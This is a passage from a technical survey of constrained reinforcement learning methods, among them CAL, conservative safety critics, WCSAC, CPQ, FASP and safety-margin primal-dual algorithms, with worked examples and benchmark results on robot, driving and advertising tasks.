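Wu and colleagues tested CAL on five Safety Gym navigation tasks and four running tasks. For navigation, they used a version of Safety Gym that other researchers had modified to speed up training. In the running tasks, the cost is the robot's speed, and the limit is half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reaches after a million steps. Each result is an average over six random seeds. CAL used six critics for navigation and four for running. The researchers set k to 0.5 on every task except one, where they used 0.8, and c to 10 on every task except three of the running tasks, which needed 100 or 1,000.

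With the same small amount of data, CAL clearly outperformed all three off-policy baselines on every task. The baselines were SAC with the PID multiplier of Stooke and colleagues; WCSAC, which evaluates a policy by its worst outcomes instead of its average cost; and CVPO, which replaces the usual alternation between policy and multiplier updates with an expectation-maximisation procedure. CAL exceeded the cost limit much more often without the uncertainty term (k = 0) and oscillated severely without the penalty (c = 0).

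Five on-policy baselines each trained on 5 million steps of experience, 10 to 50 times as many as CAL used. CAL's reward was generally comparable to the best baseline's, though one baseline, IPO, had a higher reward on several navigation tasks. None of the five baselines stayed within the cost limit on all tasks.

CAL needed less experience but not less computation, because it usually made 20 updates per step and trained every critic in each one. In tests with two, four, six and eight critics, more critics generally lowered cost, but the benefit was clear only on the hardest of the three tasks.

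Later comparisons are less favourable to CAL. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), Li and colleagues tested it against their own algorithm, COX-Q, which keeps CAL's augmented Lagrangian but uses critics that predict a distribution of costs. In their navigation tests, the cost estimates of CAL and the other off-policy baselines were either too high or unstable. However, Li and colleagues ran CAL with one update per step instead of the original 20, to keep it from becoming too conservative where costs are sparse.

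They also trained agents to drive in simulated traffic. Each collision, road departure or severe traffic violation had a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. The table gives collisions in 2,000 test episodes, then collisions and road departures during training.

| Scenario | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 / 1,570 | 186 / 1,544 | 99 / 1,665 |
| Intersection | 33 / 1,755 | 23 / 739 | 12 / 1,123 |
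| T-junction | 55 / 1,965 | 36 / 1,675 | 21 / 1,794 |

CAL improved on SAC-Lag throughout and had the fewest unsafe events during training of the five methods tested. COX-Q, which explores more aggressively, had about half as many test collisions as CAL. Each method was trained only once per scenario, so small differences such as 186 versus 194 mean little.

### The advertising trial

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, which bids for advertising slots on behalf of its customers. Each advertiser sets a target return on investment, meaning the sales it wants per unit of spending. The bidding policy chooses a weight between 0.5 and 1.5 to scale each bid. The reward is the total that advertisers pay, and each advertiser's return must be at least its target. This constraint becomes a cost limit when cost is the negative of sales and d is the negative of the target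 multiplied by the spending. Every advertiser violates the limit at first because it has no sales yet, and can meet it only as sales arrive.

The trial lasted four weeks and covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records. The platform updated each policy once a week, using a sample of past data, and kept it fixed between updates. Caution is useful under this schedule because a policy that relies on an underestimated cost stays in use until the next update. Each advertiser switched among the competing algorithms' policies to even out differences between advertisers. The table gives payments, rescaled for confidentiality, followed by the percentage of violations of the target return. CUP is an on-policy method.

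| Algorithm | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 656.31 / 30.55% | 372.51 / 23.04% | 208.65 / 18.15% | 226.37 / 17.26% |
| CUP | 433.33 / 31.86% | 116.89 / 22.63% | 59.47 / 20.88% | 95.80 / 19.50% |
| CVPO | 374.38 / 31.66% | 92.23 / 23.44% | 25.20 / 21.38% | 51.06 / 20.52% |
| SAC with PID | 367.82 / 32.30% | 105.12 / 25.77% | 29.71 / 23.12% | 58.22 / 23.07% |
| WCSAC | 270.23 / 30.43% | 96.38 / 25.51% | 0 / 22.57% | 25.61 / 22.70% |

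CAL brought in the highest payments every week. It had the lowest violation rate in weeks 3 and 4, but WCSAC's was slightly lower in week 1 and CUP's in week 2. The payment figures are more reliable for ranking the algorithms than for measuring the differences between them. WCSAC's zero in week 3 suggests that the rescaling subtracted the lowest value. If so, CAL's 656 against CUP's 433 does not mean that CAL brought in 50% more money.

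Violations fell for every algorithm over the four weeks, by 13.3 percentage points for CAL and 12.4 for CUP, which has no uncertainty term. Most of CAL's improvement over time may therefore have come from extra data or changes in the market. CAL's violation rate was still about one in six in week 4. The trial didn't test CAL without the surcharge or without the penalty, so it can't show which of them produced the higher payments.

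### Later uses of the idea

Guo and colleagues use the same bound, the mean plus k standard deviations, for an agent that learns offline from a fixed dataset. They train a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, to imitate the behaviour in the dataset. They then train a simpler and faster policy and penalise it for deviating from the diffusion model's behaviour. They also add a term to the critics' training that raises cost estimates for the actions the policy would choose.

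The algorithm uses the bound to choose what each policy update should improve. If the bound is below d by more than a set amount, the update aims only to increase reward. If it is above d by more than a second set amount, the update aims only to reduce cost. In between, the algorithm removes from each of the two update directions the part that works against the other, then averages them. The basic version needs no multiplier, so an error in the bound leads to the wrong kind of update rather than the wrong weight on cost.

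On four running tasks with a cost limit of 10, the method incurred between 0% and 89% of the permitted cost and earned 68% to 88% of the dataset's reward range. None of the six comparison methods met the limit on all four tasks. The experiments don't test the ensemble bound, the imitation penalty and the extra critic term separately, so any of them could account for the result. Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy's cost can exceed that of the dataset's behaviour when the two are close, but the bound is weak. At γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, a divergence of 0.01 allows discounted cost to rise by about 1,400, although it can never exceed 100.

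Half of the original argument also does not apply to offline learning. The agent gathers no new data, so it cannot resolve the critics' disagreement about actions missing from the dataset. The uncertainty term therefore raises the estimated cost of those actions more or less permanently.

An agent that learns a model of its environment can add the uncertainty term earlier in the calculation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds the model's uncertainty to each step's cost before the critic sums the costs. If the model's error ranges are reliable, the resulting total is above the true cost with high probability and moves closer to it as the agent completes more episodes. The added terms accumulate over an episode, just as small biases in the critic's targets do.

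Cheng and colleagues reuse the augmented Lagrangian, the other half of CAL, for agents that act through a diffusion model while still exploring. They apply the penalty to each action's predicted cost instead of the policy's average cost. In their plots for a wheeled robot, this makes a jagged objective much smoother. They state that the change does not alter the optimal distribution of actions. However, when λ is positive, the two objectives agree exactly only for actions whose predicted cost equals the limit.

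*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest estimate instead of the standard deviation. It studies agents that adapt to a new task from their recent history, without further training. Before each action, a filter compares the remaining cost budget with the highest of four critics' predictions and makes an action less likely the further its predicted cost exceeds the budget. For the estimates 20, 22, 24 and 30, the highest is 30, which corresponds to k = 1.6. Whenever the four critics disagree, the equivalent k is between 0.58 and 1.73, so this rule is more cautious than CAL's usual setting of 0.5.

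Taking the highest of several cost estimates doesn't always give a better bound than taking their mean. Kwon and colleagues checked how often a prediction was at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the discounted prediction for the state that follows. Using the highest of four estimates instead of the mean raised this rate from 79% to 90% in a car navigation task, but lowered it from 93% to 90% in a similar task with a simpler robot. Taking the maximum also raises the prediction for the next state, which makes the condition harder to meet.

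The filter's effect on reward varied as well. With a four-legged running robot, it cut the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the return from 248 to 324. With HalfCheetah, another running robot, it cut the cost by 81% but also cut the return by 39%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that overly pessimistic estimates can make the agent avoid useful actions. Their filter compares the worst prediction with 1.25 or 1.5 times the remaining budget, depending on the task, which offsets part of the pessimism.

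## The case for critics trained to overestimate danger or to judge by bad outcomes

An uncertainty term raises a cost estimate after ordinary training has produced it. A designer can also train the critic to give a pessimistic estimate directly. Conservative Safety Critics learn to overestimate the risk of the policy's own actions. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic learns how widely an episode's cost can vary, and applies the cost limit to the worst episodes instead of the average one.

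### Training a critic to overestimate risk

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) deals with catastrophic failures, such as a walking robot falling over. A failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step has a cost of 0. The expected total cost of an episode is therefore the probability of failure, so a cost limit d of 0.03 allows the agent to fail in up to 3% of episodes.

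Their critic minimises its usual prediction error minus an extra term,

w · (average Q_c for the current policy's actions − average Q_c for the actions in the data),

where w sets the strength of the caution. The loss falls when the critic predicts more risk for what the policy would do now than for what the agent did before. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took the term from conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers reward estimates for agents learning offline, and reversed its sign.

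In a problem with a finite number of actions, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the effect of one update:

Q_c(s, a) = usual target + w(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and β(a|s) is that action's share of the data. If the data contain action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, but the policy now takes each half the time, then with w = 0.04 the update raises the predicted risk of B by 0.06 and lowers that of A by 0.015. Averaged over the policy's choices, the prediction rises by 0.0225. This average change is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy matches the data. The amount of caution depends on how far the policy has moved from its data, not on disagreement among critics. The increases also enter later training targets and accumulate from state to state, unlike CAL's uncertainty term.

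The agent uses the critic both to update its policy and to filter its actions. Before each step it draws up to 100 candidate actions from the policy and looks for those with a predicted risk of at most

(1 − γ)(d − failure rate in the previous round of training).

With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, this threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is above d, the threshold is negative and no action with a nonnegative predicted risk passes. In practice the agent takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not any candidate passes. The filter therefore brings back the selection effect. In the earlier example of actions that all cost 10, the lowest of 100 estimates averages only 5.0. Errors for similar candidates will be correlated, which reduces the effect, but the overestimation has to outweigh the rest.

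### What the guarantee requires

Each policy update also has a limit, δ, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much the action probabilities change. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γA/(1 − γ)².

The sampling error ζ in the measured failure rate shrinks as the agent runs more episodes. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates an action's added risk. The last term accounts for the change in policy, where A is the largest average change in risk in any state. If the critic overestimates risk enough, the negative term cancels the other two and the failure probability stays below d at every update.

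For realistic discount factors, the guarantee requires a lot of overestimation. The proof uses the worst case, A = 2. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is then about 2,800, and Δ would have to exceed 28. But the critic's predictions are probabilities, capped at 1, so Δ cannot be more than 2, and the guarantee could hold only if δ were below about 0.00005. Steps that small also require a very large w, because the policy stays close to its recent data, where the extra loss term adds almost nothing.

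A related theorem bounds the total number of failures during training. If the designer tightens the limit in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the total grows no faster than the square root of the amount of experience, so quadrupling the experience about doubles the bound.

### Fewer failures, but not zero

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car crosses a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block, without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of a marked area in the other. In the last, a four-legged robot must walk without falling, starting from a controller that can already stand. The limit was 0.03, and each result is an average over four random seeds.

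The method cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward. Two baselines, CPO and one that judged risk from ensemble disagreement, also reached a failure rate near zero, but much later. This favours training a critic directly to overestimate danger, although the ensemble baseline was adapted from an algorithm designed for a different purpose and was not CAL.

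The agent still failed quite often with the limit set to 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mainly blame the critic's approximation error early in training, which their theory cannot account for precisely. They also point out that the agent's only safety signal is failure, so it has to fail a few times before the critic can learn about danger. Average failures fell quickly after about 500 episodes. Stricter limits led to fewer failures in every task, but reward rose more slowly.

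### Judging a policy by its worst episodes

A limit on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single episode. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a policy that satisfies the limit on expected cost but exceeds that limit in 81% of its episodes.

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) therefore constrains the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

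CVaR_α = E[C | C ≥ q_α] ≤ d.

C is the cumulative cost, and q_α is the level that C reaches or exceeds with probability α. At α = 1, the constraint is the ordinary limit on expected cost. The table shows three policies under a limit of 25, each with ten equally likely episode costs.

| Policy | Episode costs | Mean | Worst half (α = 0.5) | Worst tenth (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 80 | 22 | 39 | 80 |
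| B | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 48 | 15 | 25 | 48 |
| C | 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 18, 25 | 9 | 14.6 | 25 |

All three are feasible in the ordinary sense, but only B and C meet the limit at α = 0.5, and only C meets it at α = 0.1. C leaves a slack φ of 16 out of a budget of 25.

The first version of WCSAC assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. Besides the mean Q_c, it learns the variance V, using the training target

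E[(c + γQ_c′)² + γ²V′] − Q_c²,

where the primes mark values for the next state and action. The CVaR is then

Q_c + m_α√V,

where m_α is the height of the standard normal curve at the point with probability α above it, divided by α. It is 0.20 for α = 0.9, 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. The algorithm is otherwise SAC-Lag with this figure in place of the cost estimate, in both the policy update and the update of λ.

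For policy A, which has a standard deviation of 24.0, the formula gives 41.2 for the worst half and 64.2 for the worst tenth. The first figure is slightly too high, but the second is well below the true value of 80. A normal curve can therefore underestimate the rare, high-cost episodes that the method is supposed to control.

### Chance and ignorance

The formula resembles CAL's upper confidence bound, but CAL uses the spread among critics, which reflects ignorance and should shrink as data accumulate. WCSAC uses the spread among episodes, which is due to chance and remains however much data the agent collects. One in ten episodes of policy A costs 80 even after a million episodes, so an agent with perfect knowledge of the environment would still have to reject the policy at α = 0.5.

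WCSAC therefore stays below the expected-cost limit wherever costs vary by chance, no matter how much data it collects. The delivery robot, for example, has a cost of 10 for careful runs and 40 for fast ones. If the worst half of its runs may cost at most 25 on average, it can drive fast in only a quarter of all runs. Its average cost is then 17.5 and its reward is 5.5 instead of 7. At α = 0.1, it can drive fast in only one run out of twenty, and its reward falls to 4.3.

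The algorithm imposes a somewhat different limit. It estimates the worst-case cost after each possible action and compares the average of those estimates with d. Suppose the robot picks one of two speeds at random at the start, and the speeds have fixed costs of 10 and 40. The algorithm accepts an even mixture because the average, 25, is within d. Its worst-case estimates include chance events that follow an action, but not the randomness in choosing the action.

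Judging by bad outcomes also gives no direct protection against ignorance, because a critic with little data can underestimate the variance as easily as the mean. The extra slack gives some protection, since policy B would remain feasible even if its true average cost were 10 higher than the critic estimated. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite limitation in Conservative Safety Critics, which address uncertainty about the estimate but not variation in the cost itself.

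COX-Q, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, tries to account for both chance and ignorance. Each of its critics predicts a set of quantiles, the levels that the cost stays below with given probabilities. The spread of the quantiles measures chance, and the critics' disagreement about each quantile measures ignorance. However, Li and colleagues warn that pooling the critics' predictions in training may make the critics too similar for their disagreement to be reliable.

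### How well the worst-case limit works

Yang and colleagues first tested WCSAC on a navigation task with one fixed danger zone and a limit of 15. They ran 300 test episodes across three random seeds.

| Method | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
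| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag met the cost limit on average, but almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes, which were far worse than the worst tenth for the agent with no limit. WCSAC with α = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst tenth below 15. Nearly all of its cost also came from those episodes, so its mean cost was less than a tenth of the limit. It had the lowest return of the five agents.

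The choice of α does not explain all of this slack. With α = 0.9, the limit allowed the worst 90% of episodes to average a cost of 15, but they averaged only 4.6. This agent also earned more reward than SAC-Lag at less than a third of the cost, so SAC-Lag was well short of the best feasible policy. With three seeds, a single bad training run could account for much of SAC-Lag's poor result.

The normal approximation failed on harder tasks. In the 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues compared it with a critic that learns quantiles and estimates the CVaR by averaging those at levels between 1 − α and 1. The table gives return and mean cost on two Safety Gym navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds.

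| Method | PointGoal | CarButton |
|---|---|---|
| Normal critic, α = 1 | 23.08 / 40.39 | 11.45 / 65.03 |
| Normal critic, α = 0.5 | 19.50 / 37.23 | 7.06 / 58.51 |
| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 15.46 / 23.41 | 1.40 / 24.02 |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 9.23 / 20.80 | 0.64 / 15.95 |
| PPO-Lag | 17.81 / 24.47 | 0.45 / 26.18 |

The agent with the normal critic far exceeded the cost limit even at α = 0.5. Its multiplier λ soon settled at a small value, apparently because the estimated CVaR was already below the limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* identifies this as a general weakness of WCSAC: λ depends on the critic's estimate of risk, so if the critic underestimates the cost of the worst episodes early in training, the penalty stays too weak. Its method bases the penalty on the agent's measured performance instead.

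With the quantile critic, the agent met the cost limit on both tasks even at α = 1, which constrains only the expected cost. The better critic therefore did more for compliance than the stricter criterion. Lowering α to 0.5 brought the cost of the worst half of episodes under the limit, to 22.6 and 20.1, but it cut the return by 40% on PointGoal and by more than half on CarButton. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neither version ensures safety during training.

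The normal critic may do better where costs are less sparse. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested it on four running tasks with α = 0.1 and a limit of 25. The worst tenth of test episodes met the limit on all three seeds for HalfCheetah and Ant, but not for Hopper and Walker2d. Those agents used a fixed λ of 5, so an underestimate could not weaken the penalty as it does in the original algorithm.

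### Learning from a fixed dataset

The case for a pessimistic critic is stronger when an agent learns offline, because it cannot run new trials that would reveal when a cost estimate is too low. A common precaution is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this can conflict with the cost limit. If half of the data come from an unsafe policy, a policy that imitates the data will be unsafe too, and deleting the unsafe half would discard the most rewarding examples.

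Xu and colleagues' method, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A neural network trained to compress the dataset's actions flags candidate actions unlike those in the dataset. An extra term in the cost critic's loss then raises the average predicted cost of flagged actions to 1.5 times the limit. Familiar actions should keep their ordinary estimates. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method applies the term to whatever actions the policy would take. Xu and colleagues argue that offline this would penalise good, familiar actions as well.

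The raised estimates also raise the predicted cost of nearby familiar actions, and Xu and colleagues found that the critic worked badly with a Lagrange multiplier. Instead, they treat any action with a predicted cost above d as earning nothing, both when computing the reward critic's targets and when improving the policy. This is stricter than a limit on average cost, because each action has to meet the limit individually. Even with an exact critic, the delivery robot could never drive fast, so it would earn 4 instead of 7.

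Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three running robots, with motor torque as the cost and a limit of 30. Each dataset contained two million steps, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ achieved higher reward than the offline baselines that used multipliers, while meeting the limit. Its cost was sometimes well below 30, which they attributed to the network wrongly flagging familiar actions as unfamiliar.

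CPQ did not do well in later tests. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran it on nine circling, running and speed-limit tasks. It exceeded the cost limit on four of them and averaged 2.7 times the limit, mostly because of one task where it reached 15 times the limit.

Tao and colleagues' own method, FASP, raises estimated cost and lowers estimated reward for both unsafe and unfamiliar behaviour. It scores every step in the dataset by the largest cost that follows within a set number of steps, with later costs discounted. This marks an action as unsafe if it soon leads to a cost, even if it has no immediate cost. A generative model then produces more examples of unsafe behaviour and examples unlike anything in the data, and the critics train on these with a lower limit on cost and an upper limit on reward.

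FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks. Its reward averaged 0.72 on a scale set by the range of rewards in the dataset, and its cost averaged 8% of the limit. Among the baselines whose average cost was also within the limit, the highest reward was 0.56, from one that imitated only safe examples. However, FASP never used more than 21% of the limit on any task. How much it uses depends largely on how many steps ahead it checks for danger, as this table of reward and share of the limit used shows.

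| Steps ahead | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 14 (default) | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On CarCircle, the default setting earns a third less reward than a 6-step warning, which stays within the limit. On the other two tasks, 6 steps are too few. Tao and colleagues could compare the settings because they had simulators to test in. A designer with only a dataset would have to guess which setting to use, and a long warning could lose most of the reward.

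Such a guess would be less risky if the designer could adjust the policy after training. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a sequence model to generate actions, using learned reward and cost estimates as a penalty during training. The model outperformed strong offline baselines across 38 tasks and can follow a different cost limit without retraining. A designer could therefore start with a low limit and raise it as they measure the policy's true cost.

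## The case for an internal limit below the true one

A designer who suspects that a cost critic reads too low can leave the critic alone and lower the limit instead. The agent then trains against d − κ, and the safety margin κ absorbs whatever error remains. The multiplier update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated cost − (d − κ))).

This changes one number in an existing algorithm and needs no extra critics.

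With κ = 5, the delivery robot trains against an internal limit of 20. If its critic is accurate, the robot drives fast in a third of its runs, with a true cost of 20 and a reward of 6. The margin was unnecessary in this case and lowered the reward by 1. If the critic underestimates the cost by 5, the robot drives fast in half of its runs, with a true cost of 25 and a reward of 7, the most that any feasible policy can earn. Without the margin, the same critic would have led to a cost of 30.

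### How large the margin has to be

If the critic underestimates the cost of every policy by b, the margin must be at least b. When the error varies between policies, the margin only has to match the underestimation for policies right at the true limit, as long as the critic's estimates are higher for policies with higher true costs. Suppose again that the critic is correct about careful driving but estimates the cost of fast driving as 30 instead of 40. Without a margin, the robot's true cost was 32.5, which is 7.5 over the limit. A margin of 5 is enough to prevent this, because the estimated cost then reaches the internal limit of 20 when the robot drives fast in half of its runs, and the true cost of that policy is 25, which equals the true limit.

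A margin that is too small may have no effect. If the critic estimates the cost of fast driving as 20, the robot drives fast all the time, at a true cost of 40. A margin of 5 doesn't change this, because the estimate of 20 still meets the internal limit. A margin of 10 brings the true cost down to 25.

There is also a maximum useful value of κ. The robot's safest behaviour, careful driving, has a slack φ of 15, so if the critic is accurate and κ is 16, no policy can meet the internal limit and λ rises without bound.

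A designer who converts the limit to the critic's discounted scale must convert the margin too.

### Uncertainty terms as variable margins

CAL, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, accepts a policy if the critics' mean estimate plus k standard deviations is at most d. Moving the second term to the other side gives

mean estimate ≤ d − k × standard deviation.

So the uncertainty term is a safety margin whose size depends on the policy. For the four estimates 20, 22, 24 and 30, with k = 0.5, the margin is 1.9, and it falls to 0.4 after the further training in that example. When the robot's surcharges were 1 for careful driving and 3 for fast driving, it drove fast in 44% of its runs. A fixed margin of 1.9 would have produced the same behaviour.

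The two devices affect the choice between actions differently. Suppose the robot has two fast routes, each with a reward of 10 and an estimated cost of 40, but the surcharge is 1 for the familiar route and 6 for the unfamiliar one. With a fixed margin, the two routes score the same. With the surcharges and λ = 0.2, the unfamiliar route scores one unit lower, so the robot avoids it.

An uncertainty term steers the agent away from unfamiliar actions, which helps against the selection effect. Under a fixed margin, the agent still favours whichever action's cost the critic underestimates most, so the margin has to be large enough to cover that underestimate. A fixed margin has the advantage of not discouraging the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, but it keeps reducing reward after the estimates have become accurate, unless the designer shrinks it as data accumulate.

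### A margin that shrinks with the data

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, worked out such a schedule for problems with finitely many states and actions. They measure a policy's cost as a weighted average per step, and their constraints set lower bounds. When those constraints are rewritten as upper limits on cost, their algorithm trains against d − κ.

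The algorithm has no cost critic. It works with the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that an agent spends in each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, which turns the problem into a linear programme. The algorithm starts from equal shares and repeats the following steps T times:

1. Draw a state and an action, usually in proportion to the current shares but sometimes uniformly at random.
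2. Ask a simulator which state comes next.
3. Use the sampled cost and the internal limit d − κ to update λ.
4. Update a second set of multipliers, which penalise shares that no actual policy could produce.
5. Increase the shares of combinations that look good at the current multipliers.

At the end, the algorithm averages the T sets of shares and converts the average into a policy. In each state, the probability of an action is that action's fraction of the time spent in the state.

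The margin is

κ = (2C/(1 − γ)) · √(m S A log(SA)/T),

where S, A and m are the numbers of states, actions and limits, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Four times as many samples halve the margin, because sampling error shrinks at the same rate. If the robot's margin shrank in this way from 4 to 2 to 1, its lost reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2.

The margin κ has to cover two errors. Let ε be the loss of reward that the designer will accept. For small ε, κ = 2εφ when using the fewest samples that the theorem allows. Learning error uses at most half of this, so the averaged shares meet the true limit with at least εφ to spare. But these shares are only approximately consistent with the behaviour of a real policy, and converting them into one can raise the cost by up to εφ, which is the other half of the margin. With φ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, for example, the margin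 is 0.004, and each error can use up to 0.002 of it.

The main theorem is that the resulting policy has an expected cost of at most d and an expected reward within ε of the best. A corollary is that with κ = 0, the same algorithm's expected cost may exceed d by up to ε. Both versions need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so in theory removing the violation increases the data requirement by at most a constant factor. The earlier method that achieved zero violation needed a number proportional to 1/ε⁵. The margin lowers the best achievable reward by at most κ/φ.

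The theorem can still require a very large number of samples, because κ must be at most φ/2. With 100 states, ten actions, one limit, γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.2, meeting this condition takes about 28 billion samples if C is 1, and about 11 million if C is 0.02, the value Bai and colleagues chose for a small queueing simulation.

The schedule is also unsuitable for a critic with a lasting bias. The proof assumes unbiased samples, whose errors average out. If a deep critic still underestimates the cost by 5 after a million steps, the agent needs a margin of 5, and a margin that shrinks as 1/√T will eventually fall below that.

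### The same device in policy gradient methods

A table of shares is impractical when there are very many states, so *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) applies the margin to policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. Its algorithm updates the parameters using the natural policy gradient, which scales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's action probabilities. After each update, the algorithm measures cost in simulated runs and compares it with the internal limit, d − κ.

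The formula for the margin κ contains several terms that shrink with more updates and samples, but the term φ√ε_bias does not shrink. The quantity ε_bias measures how poorly the chosen kind of policy can represent the ideal update, so an agent with a restricted network needs a permanent margin. This setting is closer to that of a deep agent than the setting of the 2021 theorem is, although the multiplier still relies on unbiased measurements of cost and not on a learned critic.

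They tested the method on a random problem with ten states, five actions and γ = 0.8. After 7,000 updates, the policy was within the limit with κ = 0.5, but some violation remained with κ = 0. The reward converged about equally well in both cases. However, the margin was not small. The discount weights sum to 5, so 0.5 corresponds to 0.1 per step, a tenth of the range from which the researchers drew the costs. They compared only these two values, so we can't tell from this test whether a smaller margin would have been enough.

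A margin can be useful even when the agent knows every cost exactly. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a case where the policies can still exceed the limit on average, because the multiplier λ takes time to reach the right value. The average excess over T updates falls in proportion to 1/√T, and a margin of the same order removes it.

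*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains how to choose the margin κ in general. If some strictly safe policy exists, tightening the limit by κ lowers the best achievable reward by an amount at most proportional to κ. The designer can therefore shrink κ at the same rate as the algorithm's average violation, while keeping κ large enough to cancel that violation, and the reward error still falls at its original rate. In the paper's most general setting, that rate is only T^(−1/3), where T is the number of updates, so halving the margin takes eight times as many updates.

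### Optimistic costs with a pessimistic multiplier

These methods learn mostly in simulation, where violations do no harm. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that learns while it acts, so every policy it tries incurs real costs. Its algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, combines a margin with deliberately low cost estimates.

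For each action, the algorithm lowers the estimated cost and raises the estimated reward, by more if the agent has rarely tried the action. Unfamiliar actions therefore look attractive, the opposite of what happens in CAL. All the caution is in the multiplier update for episode k,

λ ← max(0, λ + optimistic cost + ε_k − d),

which amounts to training against d − ε_k. The policy pays λ/(φH√k) per unit of cost, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The margin is

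ε_k = 5H²√(S³A) · (log(k/ν) + 1)/√(k log(k/ν)),

where ν is a small constant that depends on the permitted probability of failure. Apart from the logarithms, this margin also shrinks as 1/√k.

Low cost estimates would normally lead to overspending, so the margin has to outweigh them. Adding up the multiplier updates gives

total excess cost ≤ total underestimation + final λ − total margin.

After K episodes, the total margin is about 10H²√(S³AK log(K/ν)). The total underestimation is at most about 8H²√(S³AK log(K/ν)), plus smaller terms. The difference between these totals is enough to cover the final λ, which grows only as H²√K. The total excess therefore stays below a constant with high probability, however long the agent runs. The total loss of reward grows roughly as √K, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

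That constant can be enormous. With ten states, five actions, ten steps per episode, a slack φ of 2 and a 5% probability of failure, the margin takes about 50 billion episodes to fall to φ/2, where the proof can start to rely on it, and the bound allows for violations until then. Worst-case formulas of this kind usually overstate the difficulty, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the limit in early episodes. The algorithm also needs the value of φ in advance, though not a policy that achieves it. Their other algorithm, OptPess-LP, keeps every episode's expected cost within the limit but must start from a known strictly safe policy.

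### What "zero violation" means

Of these guarantees, only that of OptPess-LP applies to each policy individually. The table shows three possible sequences of four policies under a limit of 25. The running excess is the total cost so far minus the total budget so far, and the last column counts only the amounts above the limit.

| True costs of successive policies | Average | Last policy | Highest running excess | Total overspending |
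|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 40, 10, 40 | 25 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The 2022 theorem of Bai and colleagues, like the results of Ding and colleagues and Ying and colleagues, concerns the average over all the policies from training. By this measure, all three sequences have zero violation, including the second, whose last policy is 15 over the limit. Practitioners usually deploy only the final policy, and these theorems do not guarantee that it meets the limit.

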